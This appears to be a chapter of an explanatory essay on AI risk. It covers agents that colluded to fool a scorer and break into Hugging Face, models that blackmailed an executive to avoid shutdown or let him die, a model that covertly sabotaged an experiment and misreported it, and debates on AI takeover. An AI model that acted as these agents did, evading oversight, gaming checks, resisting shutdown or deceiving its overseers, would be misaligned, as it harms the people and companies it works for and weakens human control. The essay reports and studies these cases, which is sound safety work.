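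Copies can also diverge as they work. Within a day, two copies with the same weights may read very different things and may reach different conclusions about what to do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents run by OpenAI cooperated for days in ways the company had not intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

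OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI switched off the models' usual cyber filters, as AISI did in its hacking tests. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, although nobody had intended this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

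The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could download software from a shared internal server. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were using the same server. It worked out how to leave a message there asking for help. Within about three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

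The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without using the flaws. But they concluded from the paper that introduced the test that an automatic scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set up joint projects to fool it. The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to another with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them.

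Some agents hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day the agents broke into the company's servers. By that afternoon most messages on the board concerned the attack, and about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

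Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. Staff found an earlier message board after a security alert on 27 June, but those on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence.

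### Why the agents worked together

Olson's argument applies to ways of fooling the scorer, because once any agent had found one, all of them could use it. Each could have read the board, contributed nothing and waited. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free riding. Agents shared their discoveries, and some passed on their notes as their own budgets ran out. They seldom asked for anything in return, although a few traded favours.

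Some also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently and promised to report back, but the others never heard from it again. They watched the board for ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

This looks like Shulman's superorganism, but many of the agents that made sacrifices had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that thought they had already spoiled their records and would fail anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before ending its run for an experiment, then agreed because it thought its own prospects were probably close to zero. Another tried to delay a promised experiment by two hours, and a third pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had invented one of the riskier experiments cancelled its own attempt shortly before submitting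 its work, because it judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

The agents' reasons for joining the attack were mostly practical too. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could receive both labels, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

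The incident is good evidence that AI agents will cooperate on a large scale when the same discovery would help all of them, but weaker evidence about what they would do if their interests conflicted. Each agent had its own budget and task, so they had little to compete for. Agents that had to share a single budget of computing time, as the clone and its maker do in Deutsch's example, might have behaved less generously.

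The agents did not all have the same weights. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds used the same board and took part in the attack, so agents did not have to be exact copies to cooperate. Being exact copies may still have made communication easier. Wijk and colleagues saw agents immediately understand messages so short that they seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the same model or a very similar one had written them.

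Training is a more direct explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents using an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents that lacked this tool improvised their own ways to communicate, and training reinforced the habit. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

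The danger in Hinton's shared learning is that a bad habit a few copies pick up in training can end up in the weights of every copy that runs afterwards. An office worker who discovers a way to falsify her expense claims would have to teach it to her colleagues one at a time, and one of them might report her.

The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote one another's work, and after one accidentally impersonated another, several began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The agents developed rules for putting a job on hold or vetoing it, and often followed them. But they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, and some of their joint work may have distracted them from their goals.

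### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack, but it is unlikely that most of them considered it and refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. Most of the other non-participants seem to have left before the attack or arrived late, so they had less chance to join. Widespread refusal would have been encouraging, because it would mean that copies of the same model often reach different moral conclusions.

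One agent refused outright after recognising that another agent was doing something malicious. Others took part but stopped short of some actions. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it continued to use stolen credentials. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One justified continuing partly by noting that its peers were doing it too.

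The group could also spread restraint. An agent that had found a way to send email considered asking a researcher for access to private data. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The attack continued around them, but the episode suggests that a few firm objectors in the right places might have some influence.

We can't conclude much from the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. Many of them had tasks they could solve, so they had less reason to look for help. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and they had more computing time for reasoning. The 1,200 that joined were therefore unrepresentative, because they were already searching for a way round the rules when they found one another. We can't use the rate at which they joined to estimate how often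 an ordinary copy of the same model would attack a stranger.

The agents also lacked the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its commercial products. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with instructions and software from those products, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell by more than 99%. The result is preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in it, but it fits the view that how an AI is deployed greatly affects how dangerous it is.

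### Failing together

Copies can do harm at the same time without communicating or even knowing about one another. In a correlated failure, many copies or related systems go wrong in the same way because of a shared cause, such as a flaw in their weights.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of its agent, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. On average there will be ten mistakes a day, however the copies are related. If the mistakes are independent, nearly every day will bring somewhere between 2 and 20, and the company can hire someone to put them right. If the copies always fail together, the company will have 99 quiet days and then one on which all 1,000 go wrong. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two copies, and $p$ is each copy's chance of failing, the variance of the number of failures is

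$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.1 between their mistakes makes the variance in the number of mistakes about 100 times as large as it would be for independent copies. Variance measures how widely the number spreads around its average. Even a modest similarity between copies can therefore cause many mistakes to occur together occasionally, instead of a few occurring at a steady rate.

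Whether failing together makes the copies more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. If each mistake costs \$100 and the company can easily afford the worst day, the total cost is the same either way. But a power grid that can survive ten failed controllers may not survive 1,000. A takeover that needs many agents to act at once would be almost impossible if they failed independently.

The agents in July spent days trying to fool a scorer because they shared the mistaken belief that it checked how they had obtained their strings. OpenAI had set up no such check, so agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had already worked out. Although over a thousand agents were using the board, the belief that they needed to fool the scorer still drove its largest projects. The mistake made the agents worse at their own tasks and much more dangerous to Hugging Face. Identical weights were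 probably not the whole cause, because the agents had also drawn on the same paper and repeated the idea to one another, much as people spread false rumours.

Correlated errors also weaken the checks that people rely on. In the Bun project, at least two copies reviewed what another had written. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. But 10% will if they miss the same ones, because the second review then catches nothing new.

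Wijk and colleagues had to worry about this in their own investigation. The records were too long for people to read in the time available, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case the reviewer failed to make clear that an act was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case of a reviewer lying but could not rule it out. Their findings about what the agents did are more reliable than those about motives, because the actions can be checked against messages on the board and Hugging Face's own records.

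Perhaps the most worrying correlation was in the agents' failure to alert a human to what was going on. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered doing so, and none of those went ahead. If each person in a conspiracy of 700 independently had just a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody would do so is $0.99^{700}$, or less than one in a thousand. This is why large human conspiracies are hard to keep secret. But 700 copies that share a disposition to keep quiet are little more likely than a single copy to alert anyone.

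The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since some of them saw no obvious way to reach a person, while a human employee usually knows how to reach a manager. A clear reporting channel might have led some agents to report. If a developer trained a model to use such a channel reliably, the correlation between copies' behavior would help, because nearly every copy would then be a potential informer.

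Shared weights also make it possible to stop or correct many copies at once. By 25 July OpenAI had ended all use of the research model, and it locked the model's weights away. Nobody could stop 700 human hackers with a single decision. The decision worked because OpenAI still controlled the weights.

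## Whether machines' goals are likely to be worse than people's

When the company interviews a new administrator, it assumes without asking that she would feel bad about ruining a colleague and wouldn't wipe the servers just to empty her queue of requests. This is true of nearly every candidate, so the company only has to look out for the exceptions. It can't assume the same of its AI agent, and because every copy has the same weights, anything that training got wrong will probably be wrong in all of them.

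### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI built with today's methods to end up with very different values from ours. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, they argue that upbringing works on children only because children's brains are already built to respond to it. Some children learn to be kind and others cruel, but both are human traits that the brain is in some sense ready to acquire. The Soviet Union tried to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man and failed because people's ordinary drives kept coming back. An AI put through the same programme, or through kindergarten, would start with a different design and might learn something else entirely.

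What it does learn depends on what its developers can measure, and they can measure behaviour much more easily than goals. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a neural network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers, presumably because doctors often photograph a growth with a ruler beside it. Like the agent that ignored the coin, the network performed correctly for the wrong reason.

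Another commenter there thinks the problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable. A clever enough system will behave well in training whatever its goals are, because behaving badly would lead its developers to change it. Similarly, an honest job candidate and a thief will both tell an interviewer that they would never steal, so the answer doesn't help the company tell them apart.

Like the orthogonality thesis, this argument shows only that strange goals are possible, not that they are likely. Training might still produce ordinary goals much more often than strange ones, especially if the system starts with a lot of human material to draw on.

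### Characters learned from human writing

Language models do have such material, since they first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. If Amodei is right that they pick up humanlike characters from that writing, the agent may share more of the administrator's attitudes than we would expect from its design.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another part of their supplement, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. Predicting them doesn't make her drunk, and if it did, she would mix them up and her predictions would get worse. Similarly, a model could predict what angry people write without being angry. People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, which works because their brains have the same basic structure. A language model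 doesn't have this shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model's kindness is a performance, and that whatever produces it isn't very human.

If a performance never stops, it might not matter what lies behind it. Patel made a similar point on his podcast to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoting the saying that you are who you pretend to be. Children who have to act in line with their culture's values gradually come to hold them. Patel added that models "don’t really scheme against us", a claim that became harder to defend after more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents spent several days trying to fool a scorer. Carlsmith cautioned that even people's words don't always reflect what determines their choices.

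The LessWrong commenters had the same argument. One held that someone who plays a role in every relevant circumstance has become that person. Another answered that having just taken over the world is a circumstance far outside anything in training, so we might not learn much from a good record up to that point. Both sides can accept that a model usually acts like a kind assistant. The real disagreement seems to be over whether it would keep doing so in a situation unlike any it had encountered.

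One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a model's character can affect much more than the task it is doing. According to Amodei, the company trained Claude in some of its real training environments where it could cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated anyway, and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find flaws in the environments. Cheating no longer implied anything bad about Claude, and the other bad behaviour stopped.

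A system that had learned only to get high scores would have had no reason to behave differently because of this change, so the result fits Amodei's account. But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an actress who learns she is playing a villain will also behave like one. We can't tell from the experiment whether the villainy was "real". For the company it makes little difference, because an agent that reliably acts like a villain will do the same damage either way.

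Humanlike characters can also be bad ones. Amodei points out that models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and might come to expect the same of themselves. They might develop personalities that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. A model might also conclude that it is in a video game that it can win only by defeating all the other players. Anthropic tries to counter such risks by training Claude on a document that describes the character it should have. Amodei compares this to a child imitating the virtues of people in books. He expects it to work well in new situations, though he says there is no way to know for sure.

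### The case for fearing people more

Those comments were on *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a post in which Tom Davidson asks whether, if somebody did take over the world, we would rather it was a machine or a person. He leans towards the machine, though he calls the post a rough research note and gives many reasons against his own conclusion.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards us for it, because other people can't watch us all the time or read our thoughts. Developers can watch a model throughout its training and reward it for kindness far more often than any parent could reward a child. Davidson finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and thinks this is because of how developers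 train them.

That may not last. Davidson expects future systems to do much more of their training in automated environments, where a program checks whether the task is finished and nobody checks whether the AI was considerate. Such training might produce a desire to make progress every minute, to avoid anything that isn't strictly necessary, or to avoid seeing a clock that shows the task is running late. These desires would be useful in office work, but an AI that took over the world with few other desires might use the future for something that no person would value.

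One of the LessWrong commenters also doubts that we can compare models with people by how nicely they talk. People talk more nicely than they act, and a model that faced the same temptations might act much as they do. Models may also be more polite than people for commercial reasons. A restaurant chain may serve its customers more politely than an independent café, because one rude waiter can damage the whole chain. An AI company has a similar reason to keep its model polite, but that reason would disappear if the company no longer controlled the model.

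### Why takeover changes the comparison

Most people would never try to take over the world, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either, so we need to compare the people who would with the AI systems that would. Looking only at cases in which takeover happens, which statisticians call conditioning on takeover, can reverse the result of comparing all people with all AI systems. Similarly, a courier who is usually early but very erratic may, when he is late, be much later than one who always arrives at about the right time.

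The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose we could score the goodness of an agent's values. People's scores have an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, while AI systems' scores have an average of 1 and a spread of 3. Both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose too that any agent scoring below −1 would seize power if it could. For a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the average score of the agents below a line $t$ is

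$$\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$, and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $a$. For people, $a$ is −1 and the average is 0 − 0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For the AI systems, $a$ is −2/3 and the average is 1 − 3 × 0.319/0.252, or about −2.8.

| Group | Average | Spread | Share below −1 | Average of those below −1 |
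|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |
| AI systems that vary as little as people | 1 | 1 | 2% | −1.4 |

The AI systems are better than people on average, but they vary much more, go wrong more often, and are much worse when they do. The last row shows that the spread is responsible, since AI systems that varied as little as people would be slightly better than people even among those that seized power. With these averages, the AI systems become the worse group once their spread exceeds about 1.25, so the difference in spread needn't be huge to cancel out their better average.

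Davidson drew a graph like this and then decided it wasn't quite right. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its long-term aims are than on whether it respects the law, other people's property and orders to stop. Someone with excellent aims might take over because she is sure she knows best, and a thoroughly selfish person might never break a rule.

To allow for this, suppose that the least law-abiding 16% of people and 25% of AI systems would take over, instead of those with the worst values. If respect for rules had nothing to do with good values, those who took over would be typical of their groups, with averages of 0 for people and 1 for AI systems, and we should prefer the AI. If the two were perfectly correlated, we would get the figures in the table and should prefer the person. The people and AI systems who took over would have equally good values on average if the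 correlation were about 0.44, assuming that it is the same in both groups. So the answer depends on this correlation, which nobody knows, as well as on how much AI systems' values vary.

Seizing power may be stronger evidence of bad aims in a person than in an AI. Davidson suspects that the people who would seize the world are unusually bad, with the self-absorption, manipulativeness and coldness that psychologists call the dark triad. People also do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien values would have no reason to want anyone to suffer, and developers will try not to encourage such wishes. Training might also give an AI good aims but fail to make it accept correction. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI doesn't obey people, but only moderate evidence that it wants bad things. This argument is weaker if AI systems take their characters from human writing,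 because they could then learn revenge from us.

Davidson also expects an AI clever enough to take over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler would, for instance in responding to threats. He admits that a human ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid the same mistakes.

The most important reply to him concerns extinction. A LessWrong commenter argues that almost no competent person wants everybody dead, whereas an AI that had escaped its makers' intentions could have all sorts of goals, many of which would leave no room for people. He says that most of what people want beyond food and shelter, they want from other people, whether that is love or fear. Even a cruel dictator would probably keep some of us alive, and the survivors' descendants might eventually be free. Someone else answered that AI companions could be funnier and friendlier than human ones, so a dictator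 with no scruples might replace us. That is possible, but the dictator would first have to lose interest in human beings, and an alien AI might never have had any.

Davidson's argument is about how bad a takeover would be, but the danger also depends on how likely it is. We might prefer an AI ruler to a human one and still think an AI takeover is the bigger risk. Nobody has measured how much AI systems' values vary in the situations that matter, and the kindness of today's models in ordinary conversation is mainly evidence about their average values.

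### Other people's values

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that creatures who shared most of our desires but lacked one crucial one would produce a catastrophe if they could get exactly what they wanted. Their example is a superintelligence that cares about everything good except novelty, though they don't think this will happen.

The reasoning behind this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide when people try too hard to maximise it. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices because each developed from the same everyday cases. But an agent with unlimited power would search every possible arrangement of the world for the one that scores highest on its own values. The two sets may no longer agree at all about such extreme possibilities, so the best world by one could be worthless by the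 other.

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines. He compares a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness with one who wants to minimize suffering. They might read the same blogs and give to the same charities, but if each could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. He adds that some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated pleasure, an outcome that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would be as dangerous with absolute power as a machine that turned everything into paperclips.

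One reason to expect machines' goals to be worse is that people have similar brains and would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People's values start out closer to one another's than to an AI's, but the argument from Goodhart's law doesn't establish how close is close enough. Taken to its limit, the argument leads to the absurd conclusion that you can't trust even yourself next year, because your values may change a little when you read a book or fall in love.

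Carlsmith expects that a great many people would run the universe far better than a paperclip maximiser would. But he doubts that we should judge anyone, human or machine, by what they would do as an all-powerful dictator. People with different values mostly live together by making sure that nobody gets that much power. If we don't trust an AI with absolute power, the problem may be the power as much as the AI.

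A commenter on the essay takes this further, arguing that most of us are probably better off among 8 billion people than we would be among 800 million, which would not be so if every new person with different values made the world worse for us. We might also benefit from adding AI systems somewhat cleverer than us. This seems right as long as they don't act together against us. Carlsmith warns that several competing AI systems would be little comfort if all of them were indifferent to people and held nearly all the power between them.

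### The charge of prejudice

The economist Robin Hanson suspects much of this fear is prejudice. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he wrote that people have a long history of singling out groups as dangerously different, and that some "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". He expects companies to design AI systems that think and act roughly like people, because the systems will have to do jobs that people do now. He also expects customers to want AI that behaves well, and its makers to suffer if it doesn't. He accepts that an AI might act strangely in unusual situations or deceive people when it can get away with it, but says the same of human employees. He thinks the worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from the owners.

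Hanson also thinks people's values have changed enormously over time and will keep changing, with or without AI. If we don't feel entitled to control what our distant descendants care about, it may be unfair to insist on controlling what AI systems care about.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that the thinkers Hanson has in mind aren't worried about silicon. Yudkowsky would be happy to care about the welfare of a conscious machine. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count themselves among the people who love the strange minds that humanity might one day build. Carlsmith also points out that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, it isn't prejudice to worry when Bob gets a lot of power.

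Whether AI is like Bob depends on evidence about AI, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson concludes too quickly that AI trained to fit into the economy will have values like ours. The administrator and the agent might both clear their queues for years while wanting quite different things. Carlsmith takes the point about our descendants seriously. If their values would horrify us even after careful thought, we have a reason to worry about them too, and he admits he is uncomfortable with controlling either them or AI.

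A commenter on that essay argues that treating all AI systems as one side is another kind of prejudice. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a team. AI systems might not see themselves as a team either, and then one that plotted would risk being reported by the others. This was a reasonable expectation, but the attack on Hugging Face counts against it, since none of the agents alerted a human.

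### What models do under pressure

Arguments about the goals AI might have are now easier to test. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a business goal and control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced, and the researchers discouraged it from raising this with its human colleagues. In one scenario, described by VentureBeat, Claude learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. It wrote to Johnson and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

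Models from other companies did the same. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some explained why in their written reasoning. LawAI, a legal commentary, reports that GPT-4.5 described the threat to its existence, then decided that using Johnson's "sensitive personal situation" was the best strategy. LawAI argues that if a human extortionist had written this, a court would call it intent, not error.

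In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Willison reports that DeepSeek-R1 let him die in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22% and GPT-4.5 in 7%. All these models run on chips, so differences this large must come from something else, most likely how their makers trained them.

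Willison called this scenario "particularly contrived", and many people have criticised the experiments for steering models towards bad behaviour. The criticism is fair if someone takes 96% as a forecast of how often an office assistant will blackmail someone, because most assistants never come across an affair and a shutdown notice together. Amodei replies that training may accidentally contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. He points out that the experiment in which Claude saw itself as a bad person used real training environments.

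At least one AI agent has tried to coerce someone in a situation that nobody had designed as a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular graphing tool, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One incident doesn't show how often this happens.

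Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Amodei reports that a model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered it internally so that it believed nobody was testing it. A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

### The experiments of 2026

Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, including in the system cards for later Claude models. But Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and a model that has learned not to blackmail anyone in a well-known scenario might still do other harm. Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and one at AISI, looked for such harm in 2026 models, using new scenarios.

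In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment because it thought the result would leave a model unable to withdraw its consent, and its managers had overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it reported that everything had gone well and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 secretly made an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although many of them blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in two.

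Twenty runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank the models. A model that never sabotages anything in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%. The researchers also developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have missed a version in which other models would have sabotaged the experiment. Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, far more often than most of the other models. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the eight where it didn't mention a test, so suspecting a test doesn't obviously explain the sabotage.

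Gemini's motive was recognisably human. A human researcher who believed that an experiment was cruel might also sabotage it after her managers ignored her. Some of us would admire her, but her managers would still have a false result. An agent with human principles can be dangerous if it is willing to deceive people for the sake of those principles.

In another scenario, a fictional founder named Marcus was closing down his company and wanted to hide \$35,000 that he had paid himself. GPT-5.5 told the investors that the lower total was due to ordinary costs, and then removed the payment from the accounts at his request, but it refused to rewrite the board's minutes. In a second run it refused to send the misleading notice, and in a third it first helped Marcus and later warned the investors without telling him. The bad goal was Marcus's, and the model failed in the way a weak or confused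 assistant would.

The rates from 2025 and all 240 runs of the sabotage scenario are for AI models, so neither includes a human rate for comparison. It would be useful to know how human assistants would have behaved, but this would be difficult to measure. Volunteers who knew the company was imaginary would have no job to lose, and an experimenter could hardly convince real employees that a colleague was suffocating.

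Economic games provide a closer comparison. In one, the ultimatum game, a player proposes how to divide some money, and another player either accepts the offer or leaves them both with nothing. A LessWrong commenter pointed to attempts to test models in situations like this, and guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western person, and that most other models were about the same or a bit worse. But the models gave up no real money by being generous, and had nothing to spend it on.

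### What dictators can teach us

We can at least look at history for evidence about people who seize power. Dictators are more relevant than laboratory volunteers because they belong to the small group that Davidson's argument is about. Hitler and Stalin show that people with values bad enough to make them kill millions sometimes gain power. But we can't infer from a few notorious cases how bad the average usurper would be, or how much the values of AI systems vary.

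None of them had the power Davidson imagines, either. He suggests that bad people often mistreat others to get something, so a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals might behave better once he was secure. A commenter on his post draws the opposite lesson from Hitler, who protected his inner circle while murdering millions of others. The commenter argues that Hitler needed that circle to rule, and that if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The historical record can't show which of them is right, because every dictator so far has needed other people.

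## What restrains dangerous people and what restrains dangerous software

Several things hold back a person who wants to do harm, including the need for other people. If the company's administrator robbed it, a court could send her to prison. She will also die, and she has to be physically somewhere while she commits the crime. These restraints work even on someone with bad goals, so they would be very useful with an agent whose goals we can't check. But they developed around people, who have bodies, and some don't carry over to software.

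### Punishing something that has a backup

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) describes challenging his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not an owner's. Making the robot's promises credible is harder than getting it to understand the clauses, because a promise is credible only if the promiser would lose something by breaking it. Dennett thinks that robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable for that. A prison cell would hardly inconvenience a robot unless its makers gave it a longing to roam that it couldn't switch off, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if someone had kept the software. He asks how human morality would change if people had weekly backups too. Someone who dived off a high bridge on Saturday could be restored on Sunday from Friday night's copy, with no memory of the fall.

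Deutsch replied that copies don't make an AGI invulnerable, since it would have to share its possessions with each copy it ran. Courts could also fine an AGI, which would reduce its access to resources as it does a person's. He compared an AGI that hides behind a backup to a gangster boss who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, and noted that the law already has ways of dealing with gangsters.

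Dennett may underrate permanent storage as a penalty. A backup that nobody runs can't calculate digits of pi, so an agent that cares about results in the world could lose as much from being stored permanently as from being deleted. But the court would have to find every copy. If it deleted one of a thousand copies with the same goal, the other 999 would carry on, and whoever ran them could replace the missing one within minutes, so the deletion would do very little to deter them.

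Deutsch's fines have a different weakness. An AGI can pay them only if it owns something. It would in the free society he imagines, but the company's agent owns nothing, so the company would have to pay for the agent's crimes.

Deutsch also denies that people keep their promises mainly because they fear punishment, and thinks our society couldn't work if they did. He is probably right about most people. But we have courts partly because of the rest, and we don't know which group the agent resembles.

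### Giving an AI something to lose

One way to restrain an AI that has nothing to lose is to give it something it could lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law should let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They want these rights for the sake of human safety, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. They also point out that corporations already have these rights.

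Present law would treat a misaligned AGI as a company's property. Suppose its goals overlapped with its owner's by 40%. The owner would prefer a replacement whose goals overlapped by 80%, and would switch the AGI off or reprogram it. The AGI would expect this whether it behaved well or badly, so a threat of punishment would not deter it further.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For people, "attacking" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The numbers below show how well each side does, and only their order matters.

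| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. So it attacks either way, and the same reasoning applies to people.

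Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be deleted, the most obvious right to grant an AI, would do little on its own. People would always be tempted to take it back, so a clever AI might not believe the promise. Its effect also depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose people kept the AI working for them but treated it somewhat better. The AI would have to get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people would have to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving it alone. There is enough to share if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

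Trade is different because it makes both sides richer. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use for its own purposes, and then make another deal the next month. With the numbers in the table, peace becomes better than attacking a peaceful opponent once the expected value of all future trade exceeds 2,000 for each side. The AI would then have something to lose, and fines could deter it as they deter a corporation.

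Peace would still depend on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first, however valuable trade might have been. If trade raised the value of peace to 10,000, each side should stay peaceful as long as it put the chance of the other attacking below five in six. If trade raised it only to 5,500, that chance would have to be below one in three. Salib and Goldstein hope that a long series of small, honest deals would build the trust.

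The proposal could also make AI more dangerous, because an AI that can earn money can buy computers, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that the danger depends on whether the AI would gain more by fighting than by trading, and that trading could be the better choice even for an AI that surpassed us at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time she could spend operating. They concede that the argument fails for an AI so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing, or one that wanted the energy people need to live.

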